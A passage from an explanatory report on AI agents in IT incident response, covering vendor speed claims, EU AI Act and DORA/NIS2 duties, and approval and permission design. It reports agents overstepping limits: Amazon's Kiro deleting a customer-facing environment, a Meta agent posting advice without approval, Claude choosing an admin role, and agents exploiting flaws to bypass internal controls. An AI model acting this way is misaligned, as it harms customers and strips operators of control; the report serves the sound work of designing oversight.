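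The two times cover different work, because the engineers were also reverting releases and restarting clusters, whereas the assistant only investigated. The assistant gave its answer after 8 minutes with a confidence of 0.91, but nobody knew it was right until the engineers reached the same conclusion 20 minutes later. The comparison therefore leaves out the time an engineer relying on the assistant would have needed to check its answer.

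Grafana Labs also chose this incident after it knew the result. A tool that is no faster than people on average might still have a 10% chance of being 3.5 times as fast in any one incident. Over 20 incidents, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company could describe that incident accurately and still mislead readers about the tool's average speed.

A comparison between two incidents, one with AI and one without, would be weaker still, because one fault may have been easier to find. A fair test would randomly assign incidents to engineers with or without the tool, count every incident, including those where the tool was wrong, and measure the time until customers had their service back.

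According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026), agents help engineers at Figma, a software company, resolve complex security alerts about 70% faster. To interpret this figure, a reader would have to know which alerts count as complex and whether they were equally hard before Figma introduced the agents. "70% faster" could also mean either that a 100-minute task now takes 30 minutes, or that engineers work at 1.7 times their previous speed and finish it in about 59.

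### The agent that deleted an environment at Amazon

Eight months before Somarouthu's post, Kiro was involved in an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and Amazon's response.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer who ran it and gave it the same permissions. The engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

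In a reply published the next day, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, had stopped working, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon had received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. AWS separately told The Decoder that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

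The two accounts disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Amazon did not deny that the agent had deleted the environment, though it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The Financial Times also reported that the tool had an operator's permissions. The deletion required both those broad permissions and the agent's choice to delete. Both could count as root causes under Zhao and colleagues' definition, which allows several at once.

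If access was the problem, the remedy is to give agents narrower permissions and have a second person review changes. AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. A big advantage of such controls is that nobody has to understand why the model issued a command, since a blocked command does no damage.

If the agent's judgement was also at fault, giving it the same permissions as a careful engineer isn't enough. Permissions for people rely partly on their judgement about when to use them. An engineer may need the power to delete an environment once a year and would think hard before using it, but an agent with the same power might use it to fix a small problem. Somebody would then have to review the agent's plan as well as its permissions.

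Kiro asks for approval by default, but it is also unclear whether it did so before the deletion. If it did, somebody approved the command and a second reviewer might have done the same, so the company would need to give reviewers better information. If it did not, somebody had presumably changed the setting and nobody looked at the command, so the company would need a check that engineers can't switch off.

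The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and in its public reply it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the internal reviews.

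The Decoder finds Amazon's explanation hard to reconcile with Amazon adding the safeguards only afterwards. The timing is weak evidence against that explanation, since companies also tighten access after ordinary human mistakes.

### Advice that an employee followed at Meta

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without accessing the data. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

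ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that a Meta employee acted on an AI agent's advice and exposed huge amounts of company data, including sensitive user information, to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

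The employee made an error of commission. Bono's trial was too small to measure how often professionals make such errors, and one case at Meta is not enough to measure it either. The Meta case does show that an employee can miss bad advice, and that the result can be a serious incident even at a company with plenty of AI expertise.

The agent's unapproved action was a forum post, which many companies would consider harmless. The Kiro agent also posts its diagnoses for engineers to read. Read-only access to production prevents an agent from doing damage directly, but a person who reads its advice may have the permissions to carry it out. On a forum where colleagues help one another, that person may also assume that somebody has checked the answer.

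### A day without email at Microsoft

Large outages also happen without AI agents. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed for about 24 hours, along with Outlook, Teams and other products. The outage affected governments in the United States, Australia and Japan, delayed trading firms and disrupted airline communications. Castro (2026) reports in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* that Microsoft traced the outage to a Windows defect that limited how well the software could scale. The company had introduced the defect in July without noticing. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents as the cause.

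The engineers trying to restore the service struggled to understand what was happening. In an internal memo that Reuters reviewed, a Microsoft vice president described a "fog of war". Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, which would average about one every eight seconds over 24 hours. The information they needed was in different tracking systems, so they found it hard to maintain a shared understanding of the possible causes and of colleagues' decisions.

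Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour. Part of the plan is to use more AI agents to help engineers diagnose problems and sort through data, Landymore (2026) notes in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*. Landymore is sceptical and cites the incidents at Meta and Amazon, but those involved an agent that changed a live system and one that posted advice without approval. Searching scattered records is a different task, and Palcuie found Claude far better at it than people.

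An agent might still have found the diagnosis hard. The defect was about four months old, so a search for recent releases would probably have missed it. Another executive told the internal review that the component involved had built up about ten years of failures, all within acceptable limits. A system that learns from old tickets, as SuperDRI does for Microsoft's cloud databases, could have learned from that history to treat such failures as normal.

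If engineers all start from the same AI summary and it is wrong, they may all overlook the same cause. Eleven separate chats are chaotic, but engineers in one of them may pursue an idea that the others have dismissed.

The memo disclosed three of the five groups of engineering work that Microsoft has under way. One reduces the load on struggling systems, another separates traffic by region, and the third speeds up recovery. All three could limit the damage from a fault before engineers find its cause.

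### Which reports become public

Companies choose whether to publish their experience with diagnostic agents, and those with good results have more reason to publish. Some also sell AI products, as Amazon does with Kiro, Anthropic with Claude, and Grafana Labs with its assistant. Suppose 100 companies try an agent and it helps half of them. If 40% of the companies it helped write about it, but only 2% of the others do, the public will see 20 success stories and one failure. A reader could easily conclude that the agent helps about 95% of companies.

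Some published claims come with hardly any evidence. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview with an executive of NeuBird AI, which had just released a product that puts an agent in charge of incidents and calls in people when human judgement is needed. According to the executive, installing a security patch once took a week at a very large technology company, and an agent could do it in seconds. The article contains no measurements. It discloses that the outlet's video arm was a paid media partner of the conference where the interview took place, but says sponsors have no editorial control.

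Vendors can be more cautious in their documentation than in their promotion. AWS's documentation for an agent that investigates unexpected cloud costs states that the root cause the agent identifies may be wrong, and that users should treat its analysis as a starting point.

Reports of failures are also selective. The Amazon and Meta incidents became public because journalists obtained information from inside the companies. A wrong diagnosis that wastes half an hour of an engineer's time is probably far more common, but it is too minor for journalists to report and may not even be recorded in the ticket.

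Reporting is also biased in the other direction, because a small incident becomes newsworthy when AI is involved. The Financial Times probably would not have covered the outage of Cost Explorer in one region if an engineer had typed the command that caused it. To compare agents with people, an outsider would need to know how many changes each had made and how many had gone wrong. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements do not include these counts.

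These reports are better evidence of how things can go wrong than of how often they do. One reliable account is enough to show that an agent with an engineer's permissions can delete an environment, and a company can guard against that without knowing how often it happens.

### Should agents be the first responders?

In August 2026 two engineers reached very different conclusions about how much operational work AI agents should take over. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents have transformed how people build software, while companies still operate it with the same pagers and dashboards as before. He wants agents to investigate every alert first, fix what they can, and page a person only for a genuinely new problem, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he founded a company based on it.

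Palcuie's case is strongest for routine faults at night. He calls on-call work a tax on people's sleep, attention and relationships, imposed because systems can't look after themselves. An agent that handles a familiar fault at 3 a.m. lets the engineer sleep and probably restores customers' service sooner.

Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He agrees that agents will fix many incidents, but worries about the complex ones they can't. To fix anything, an agent needs permission to act without a person. A control system that handles many different situations also has to be complex, which makes it hard for people to predict. In a difficult incident, the agent may try a repair that makes matters worse, and then try another. When people finally join, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has done since. They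 may even have to work against the agent's changes while it keeps making more.

In the shop, an agent might respond to the full disk by restarting checkout, which wouldn't help. It might then switch to the standby database, which lacks the last few orders and is also nearly full, and delete old logs to make room, including the lines that pointed to the backup job. An engineer who joins after an hour would find missing orders, a second full disk and no clue to the cause.

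Hochstein compares this with the Air France flight 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which unexpected behaviour by complex control systems played a part. He also cites a talk by OpenAI about agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get around internal controls. His scenario for operations is a prediction, and he gives no example of an outage that happened this way.

Tane's proposal works only if the agent recognises that a problem is beyond it and pages someone before it does damage. The benchmark results give some reason to doubt that it will, since Clark and colleagues found that agents often treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. An agent that has settled on the wrong cause will apply the wrong repair instead of asking for help.

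If a company had 100 incidents a year, and agents made the routine ones shorter but the two hardest much longer, the average recovery time would not reveal the problem.

| | Number of incidents | Recovery time without agents | Recovery time with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Hard | 2 | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Average of all | 100 | 34 minutes | 24 minutes |

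The company could truthfully report that it recovers 29% faster, although its two worst outages now last three times as long. A shop might accept that trade-off, but a hospital could not.

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, also expects engineers to have less practice when they take over in a hard incident. He likes the new tools, though, and designed a prototype of a self-repairing system at LinkedIn in 2012.

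Palcuie also worries that agents could remove an incentive to fix recurring faults. Small on-call teams repair these faults properly because they don't want to be paged again for the same problem. If an agent clears the shop's disk every few weeks while everyone sleeps, nobody has that reason to repair the backup job.

Some companies automate less than Tane proposes. At LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for managing software releases, one agent investigates an alert and writes a repair plan. A second checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, and can rewrite the plan or reject it and call in a person. If the second agent approves the plan, a third prepares a code change, which a person reviews. The Kiro team's agent can't change the production accounts. Both arrangements give up some of the speed Tane wants, since an engineer may still have to get up at night, but that engineer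 is less likely to find that an agent has already made the system worse.

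## What laws and official guidance require

Unlike the owner of a web shop, a bank or grid operator has to satisfy the law when deciding how far to trust a diagnostic agent. In the European Union, the main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024, which reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act by narrowing a definition that matters for operations tools and postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the Act with the changes marked.

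### When an operations tool counts as high-risk

An AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The category excludes nuclear energy production but could include the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. The law firm McCann FitzGerald describes these criteria as narrow in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

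The shop is not critical infrastructure, so its own tools are not high-risk. The cloud company that hosts it might be critical infrastructure, because the relevant list of essential services includes cloud computing and data centres. A vendor may not know which of its customers have critical status, since customers don't have to disclose it. The Commission says these customers can demand a compliant product in the contract without giving the reason.

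Under the amended Act, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or automate work don't qualify. In the Commission's draft, which is two months older than the amendment, the test is whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.

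A system with no safety purpose may also qualify. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission counts such a system if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. This test could cover many more operations tools, but it fits poorly with the draft's chapter on infrastructure, which excludes tools that only inform or support.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

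### Grouping alerts, recommending a breaker operation and restarting servers

A tool that only groups alerts for a cloud company is almost certainly not high-risk. The European Commission lists AI for managing trouble tickets among the tools that improve service but have no direct safety function.

The draft is much less clear about power grids because it gives two nearly identical examples with opposite results. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, but not if it does so that a human operator can check the anomalies. The Australian prototype that groups grid alarms would fit either description.

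In another example, an AI system warns a grid control centre of an impending outage, and the operator can respond by switching loads. The Commission considers this low-risk, partly because a false warning doesn't create an outage. But an operator who trusts the system may take no precautions when it fails to warn, an error of omission like those in Bono's trial. A false warning could also lead an operator to switch loads unnecessarily.

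The draft doesn't discuss a tool that recommends opening a circuit breaker. If the tool recommends this because a damaged line could start a fire, its purpose is to prevent physical harm, and it looks like a safety component. If it recommends this only to reduce energy losses, it optimises performance and is probably not one. The Commission would also consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. Grids have protective relays, which open breakers automatically when they detect a fault, so a vendor could argue that safety doesn't depend on the recommendation.

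Requiring an operator to approve each recommendation would not by itself take the vendor's system out of the high-risk category, because in the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

An agent that restarts a cloud company's servers by itself is probably not high-risk, because its purpose is to restore service. The draft's only high-risk example in digital infrastructure is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Kiro, the Amazon agent that deleted an environment at AWS, would probably not have been high-risk either. The classification depends on physical harm and very little on how autonomously a system acts. A server-restarting agent could be high-risk if the servers ran safety controls at a waterworks and the vendor marketed the agent for keeping those controls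 working.

The Commission treats linked components, including agents that pass work to one another, as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by selling the grouping, diagnosis and repair functions as three separate products that work together.

### Exemptions for preparatory work and cybersecurity

A system that would otherwise be high-risk can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for somebody else's assessment. Vendors decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but the Commission wants them to interpret the exemptions narrowly.

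Detecting duplicates and sorting items into fixed categories are procedural tasks. Scoring items, ranking them or labelling some as less useful is more than procedural because it influences the decision. A tool that merges identical alarms might therefore be exempt, but one that ranks suspected causes would not. Company-X's filter, which hides alerts it considers noise, would probably not be exempt either if a grid operator used something similar as a safety component.

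For preparatory tasks, the Commission distinguishes general information from specific recommendations. A tool that finds the written procedure for an overloaded line may be exempt, but one that recommends opening a particular breaker is not. This distinction is sensible because an operator still has to apply a general procedure to the case.

The European Parliament and Council kept the requirements for vendors to register an exempt system in an EU database and to document, before putting it on the market, why it is exempt. National authorities can ask to see that documentation.

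Tools used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The European Commission's example is a system that watches a grid's communication networks for intruders, alerts security staff, and operates independently of the technology that controls the grid. Microsoft's phishing agent would not be a safety component for the same reason.

The draft doesn't cover a security agent that can disconnect an infected computer from the network when that computer controls a turbine. The agent's purpose may be purely cybersecurity, but a wrong decision could stop or damage the turbine. An operator using this agent can't rely on the Commission's example, because the agent doesn't operate independently of the plant.

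### What providers and deployers have to do

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both. A deployer can also become the provider by changing what a system is for. For example, a grid company that sets up a general-purpose agent to prevent dangerous line faults may take on the provider's duties as well.

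| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Monitor the system in use |
| Log retention | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Instructions for use | Describe accuracy, limitations, known risks and how to read the logs | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
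| Serious incidents | Investigate, and report to the authorities | Inform the provider immediately, then the authorities |

Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the times of use and the people who checked each match. It has no such list for infrastructure. A log of only the incoming alarms and the final recommendation might satisfy the Act, but it would not show an investigator whether the agent had checked for planned maintenance.

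Six months may also be too short for faults that develop slowly. If an agent changes a backup setting in January and the disk fills up in September, the company could already have lawfully deleted the record of the change, unless another law required it to keep it longer.

#### Instructions and explanations

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain the output. This wording allows for a system that has no such features. The Act also doesn't define how much transparency is enough, or require the provider to show that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

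Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them and rely on high-risk AI, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure. So although a high-risk tool that recommends opening a breaker must keep logs and come with general information about how to interpret its output, the Act doesn't clearly require a reason for each recommendation.

The duty to describe a system's limitations may be more useful to an operator than a general right to explanations, because people in Rieger and colleagues' experiments did better once they knew of a specific weakness. But a provider that runs only a short test on familiar faults might not discover such a weakness.

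#### Oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output.

The Act doesn't require the provider to measure how often operators catch wrong advice. A provider might try to meet the duty cheaply, with a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training, but a warning doesn't give an operator the time or telemetry needed to check a diagnosis.

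The people overseeing a system must also be able to stop it in a "safe state". This is simple for an agent that only reads telemetry, but harder for one that is halfway through moving a service to a standby system, because an interruption could leave both systems unable to accept data. The Act doesn't define a safe state for such cases, so the provider has to work one out for each action the agent can take.

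#### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The provider must report sooner if it has already established that the AI probably caused the incident.

The word "irreversible" excludes many outages. The AWS service came back after the deletion, so that incident would not have met this part of the definition even if Kiro had been high-risk. An outage could still count for another reason, such as serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property.

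The definition covers incidents that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, which could include those that happen because a person followed its bad advice. Companies may still disagree with the authorities about whether the AI caused an incident. Amazon blamed the deletion at AWS on user error, and a provider could argue the same whenever an operator had approved the action.

A provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Complying will be hard for a company that rents its language model, because the model's developer may change or withdraw it at any time. The company's contract would need to guarantee access to the old version.

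### Later deadlines and missing standards

The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, many older systems will be exempt. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The amending law doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside an agent is a significant change. If it is, a provider could avoid the requirements by keeping an old language model, even when a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

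One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would tell companies in detail how to comply. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Standards still in development could fill some of the gaps, for example by defining what a log should contain.

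### Joint guidance for operational technology

Official guidance for industrial plants addresses language models more directly. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document advises operators to understand AI and its risks, decide whether a plant needs it at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

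The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough and a language model can invent plausible but false information. They place predictive models close to the machinery, where they detect equipment faults, and language models mainly in the business network, where they can work on exported data.

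The agencies don't define a safety decision, and it is unclear whether a language model makes one when it recommends opening a breaker and an operator agrees. But they warn that false information can lead decision-makers into unsafe operating conditions. This is more cautious than the European Commission's position, which treats some tools as low-risk because they only give the person deciding more options.

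#### Opaque outputs

CISA and its partners acknowledge that language models and other machine learning systems are often opaque, which makes their decisions hard to audit. They recommend exploring models and tools that make decisions easier to understand, but say it is an open question whether these are adequate for operational technology.

They also suggest that operators ask for AI outputs to document clearly how the system reached its decision. With a language model, such documentation could be falsely reassuring, because the model's stated reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They also recommend that staff learn to check AI output against other sources, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This is safer because it doesn't require knowing anything about the model. For example, an operator who hears a healthy pump running can doubt an AI diagnosis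 of pump failure.

The agencies want operators to know how often a system is wrong, and to compare its false alarms with how often real faults occur. A vendor could truthfully advertise a detector as 99% accurate if it catches 99% of faults and raises an alarm on 1% of healthy readings. If one reading in 1,000 comes from a faulty pump, that detector would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 readings, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

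The agencies recommend logging inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from any user's. A separate identity would let investigators see which commands came from the agent, though it would not have prevented the deletion at AWS.

#### Human responsibility and safe failure

The guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It therefore advises operators to limit AI's control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It also warns that staff may lose the skills they will need when the AI fails.

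A plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies recommend setting limits in advance, so that the plant switches back when the AI's performance falls below them. Staff also need written procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI. These precautions work even if nobody understands why the AI failed, but only if staff can detect the failure, and a confident wrong diagnosis may not cross any limit.

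Operators should also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back into it. This protects the plant from attackers who take over the AI and prevents a mistaken agent from moving a valve. Repairs are slower, however, because a person or another system has to carry them out.

The document states that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. It refers operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, which is also voluntary. A regulator could still adopt parts of the guidance in its rules, or a customer could include them in its contracts.

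### Rules for banks, essential services and grid operators

Some binding rules apply to operators whether or not they use AI. Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. If the shop's bank used an agent to keep its payment systems running, DORA would apply even though the agent was not high-risk under the AI Act.

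DORA requires firms to record, test, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. Under its detailed rules, the people or teams who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and carry it out. An agent that diagnosed a faulty release could therefore not approve its own proposal to roll it back. Firms may approve emergency changes afterwards, which could let an agent act before approval, but somebody still has to review what it did.

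A financial firm must also identify and document the root causes of its incidents. After a major incident, it sends its regulator a final report once it has completed the root cause analysis. A firm that buys its diagnostic agent from a vendor remains fully responsible for complying, so it can't pass on the agent's answer and blame the vendor if the answer is wrong.

The EU's NIS2 Directive, applied through national laws, sets similar rules for energy companies, cloud providers and many other essential services. After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident.

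DORA and NIS2 require companies to explain the incident, but not the AI's reasoning. An explanation of the incident is often more useful, because a regulator can check a claim such as "the disk was full" against telemetry. But neither law specifies how much evidence must support a root cause. A company could submit a fluent incident review, written by a language model, that blames the wrong component, and a regulator without access to the telemetry might not notice.

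On the North American grid, a binding standard from the reliability organisation NERC requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. An AI system can advise these operators but can't be certified itself. The standard doesn't ensure that operators have the time or evidence to question a recommendation.

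## Approval steps and audit records that allow a decision to be checked

Certification does little to help a grid operator judge a proposed action if the screen shows only "Open breaker 14?" The laws and guidelines mostly leave companies to decide which actions need approval, what the approver sees, and which records to keep so that someone can check the decision later.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

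An engineer who had to approve every query would get dozens of requests per incident and soon stop reading them. Some vendors therefore require more oversight for riskier actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

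In operations, the risk depends mainly on whether the company can undo an action and how much the action affects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm by its coding agent in this way. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The shop might sort its agent's actions like this:

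| Action | Can the shop undo it? | What it affects | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and metrics | Nothing to undo | Slight extra load | None |
| Restart one of ten copies of checkout | Yes, within a minute | A tenth of checkouts, briefly | None, within fixed limits |
| Return checkout to its previous release | Usually | All checkouts | On-call engineer |
| Switch to the standby database | Only partly, as recent orders may be missing | The whole shop | On-call engineer, after comparing the two databases |
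| Delete an environment | No | The whole shop, perhaps for good | Two people, and the agent can't run the command |

The same command can be riskier at one time than at another. Restarting one copy of the checkout service is harmless when nine others work, but not when it is the last healthy one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that judging an action may require information from outside it. Suppose the agent switches the shop to the standby database and then asks to delete "the unused database" to free space. Each request looks reasonable, but the unused database holds the only copy of the last few orders. A request for approval should therefore list what the agent has already changed.

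### Giving the agent its own permissions

The diagnostic agent in *ARGUS* has its own account with read-only credentials, unlike the agent that deleted an environment at AWS. This also limits the damage when log text written by outsiders misleads an agent.

Restricting what the agent can read can leave its diagnosis incomplete. In one of ten test faults, the account lacked permission for four of the agent's queries about a machine, though the agent found the cause from other data. In a real incident that one engineer described, the agent correctly reported that a program's files could not be downloaded. It couldn't see that a clean-up rule in AWS had deleted them, and its report gave no sign that anything was missing. It's usually better to give an agent wide read access, except to private data, and let it change very little.

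An agent also shouldn't be able to grant itself access. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control, but an automated check blocked the command. When an engineer approves a change, a separate program can run exactly the approved command, so the agent never holds the permission.

The six on-call engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* all used its diagnoses to form a first hypothesis, but all six questioned its recommended fixes. One of these fixes was to look for a missing file in the wrong online store. The engineers wanted the agent to stay read-only by default and earn further permissions gradually, for example starting with a short list of approved commands, and none proposed full autonomy.

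### How many wrong diagnoses get through

Suppose an agent diagnoses 100 incidents and gets 22 wrong, roughly the error rate of the best model on the simulated web shop in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. If a reviewer catches half of the wrong diagnoses and approves all 78 correct ones, 89 fixes go ahead, and 11 of them, about one in eight, address the wrong cause.

Bono's analysts caught roughly half of the planted attacks, but hurried reviewers may do much worse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent, and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The table applies these rates to the 22 wrong diagnoses, except in the last two rows, where the rates are assumed.

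| Reviewer | Wrong diagnoses caught | Wrong diagnoses approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 22 |
| Tester after 50 or more requests | 5% | 21 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 19 |
| Careful engineer | 50% | 11 |
| Engineer who can test the claim independently | 90% | 2 |

The testers' rates won't apply exactly here, because the testers judged commands rather than diagnoses, had no system of their own at risk, and took part in a study by a company promoting an alternative to approval requests. But the decline over a session fits what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls approval fatigue, in which people get used to the requests and approve them without scrutiny.

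Anthropic's alternative, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. This comparison doesn't measure how many safe commands the check would have blocked, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A company could use both an automated check and an engineer's review. If each catches half of the 22 wrong diagnoses, only 5 or 6 get through if their mistakes are unrelated (22 × 0.5 × 0.5), but 11 do if they miss the same ones. Both might miss the faulty checkout release on Tuesday, for example, because both would see a slow database.

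An independent test uses evidence that doesn't come from the agent. On the Tuesday, the engineer could open the list of recent releases, or block retries for a minute and watch the database recover. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if the person has an independent view.

### What a request for approval should contain

Many approval requests are hard to judge because they show the user a command but not what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

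*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Their decisions about an agent's action depended on its risk, its scope and whether it fitted the task. Time pressure affected how closely they examined it. The researchers recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible, and letting users reject an action without rejecting the overall approach, or the reverse. For example, an agent that confuses "don't restart the database yet" with "stop blaming the database" may propose another way to restart it.

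In the Tuesday case, a useful approval request might state that a restart will drop 400 waiting payments, that the shop can't recover them, and that the agent has not looked at recent releases. The last item would probably lead the engineer to check the release list first. An ordinary program should generate that item by comparing the agent's queries with a checklist, because the agent may not mention what it left out.

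It may also help to ask engineers to approve whole plans. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, so this doesn't prove that people catch more risks in a plan. Still, an engineer can review a plan once and then give separate approval only for the steps that are hard to undo.

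### When the agent should call the operator

An agent can also abstain, which means that it takes no action and calls the operator because it isn't confident enough. How confident it should be depends on the action. Suppose calling an engineer delays the repair by C minutes, and a wrong action adds W minutes to the outage. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × W extra minutes on average. It should therefore act only if

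p > 1 − C/W

With a ten-minute delay, a restart that wastes 12 minutes when wrong is worth trying at any confidence above 17%. A switch to the standby database that adds two hours when wrong requires about 92% confidence.

This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the diagnoses it gives with 95% confidence are right. If only 70% are right, each switch loses 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes on average, more than three times the delay of calling someone. A company can check calibration by grouping past diagnoses by confidence and counting how many were right in each group, if it knows the true causes.

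*ARGUS* replaced the model's own confidence rating with a rule because the rating was uncalibrated and inconsistent between runs. The rule assigns a confidence label based on the share of queries that succeeded and how many other kinds of source contributed, such as written procedures and similar past incidents. In one test, 7 of 11 queries succeeded and three kinds of source contributed, which gave the label "High". Anyone can recompute the label, but it measures how well the search went, not whether the diagnosis is right. An agent whose queries all succeeded could get "Very High" for a wrong diagnosis. One engineer warned that a high label shown early could lead the team in the wrong direction.

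*ARGUS* also has a simple form of evidence closure. If a program keeps crashing, for example, the software rejects the agent's report until the agent has retrieved the program's state and logs.

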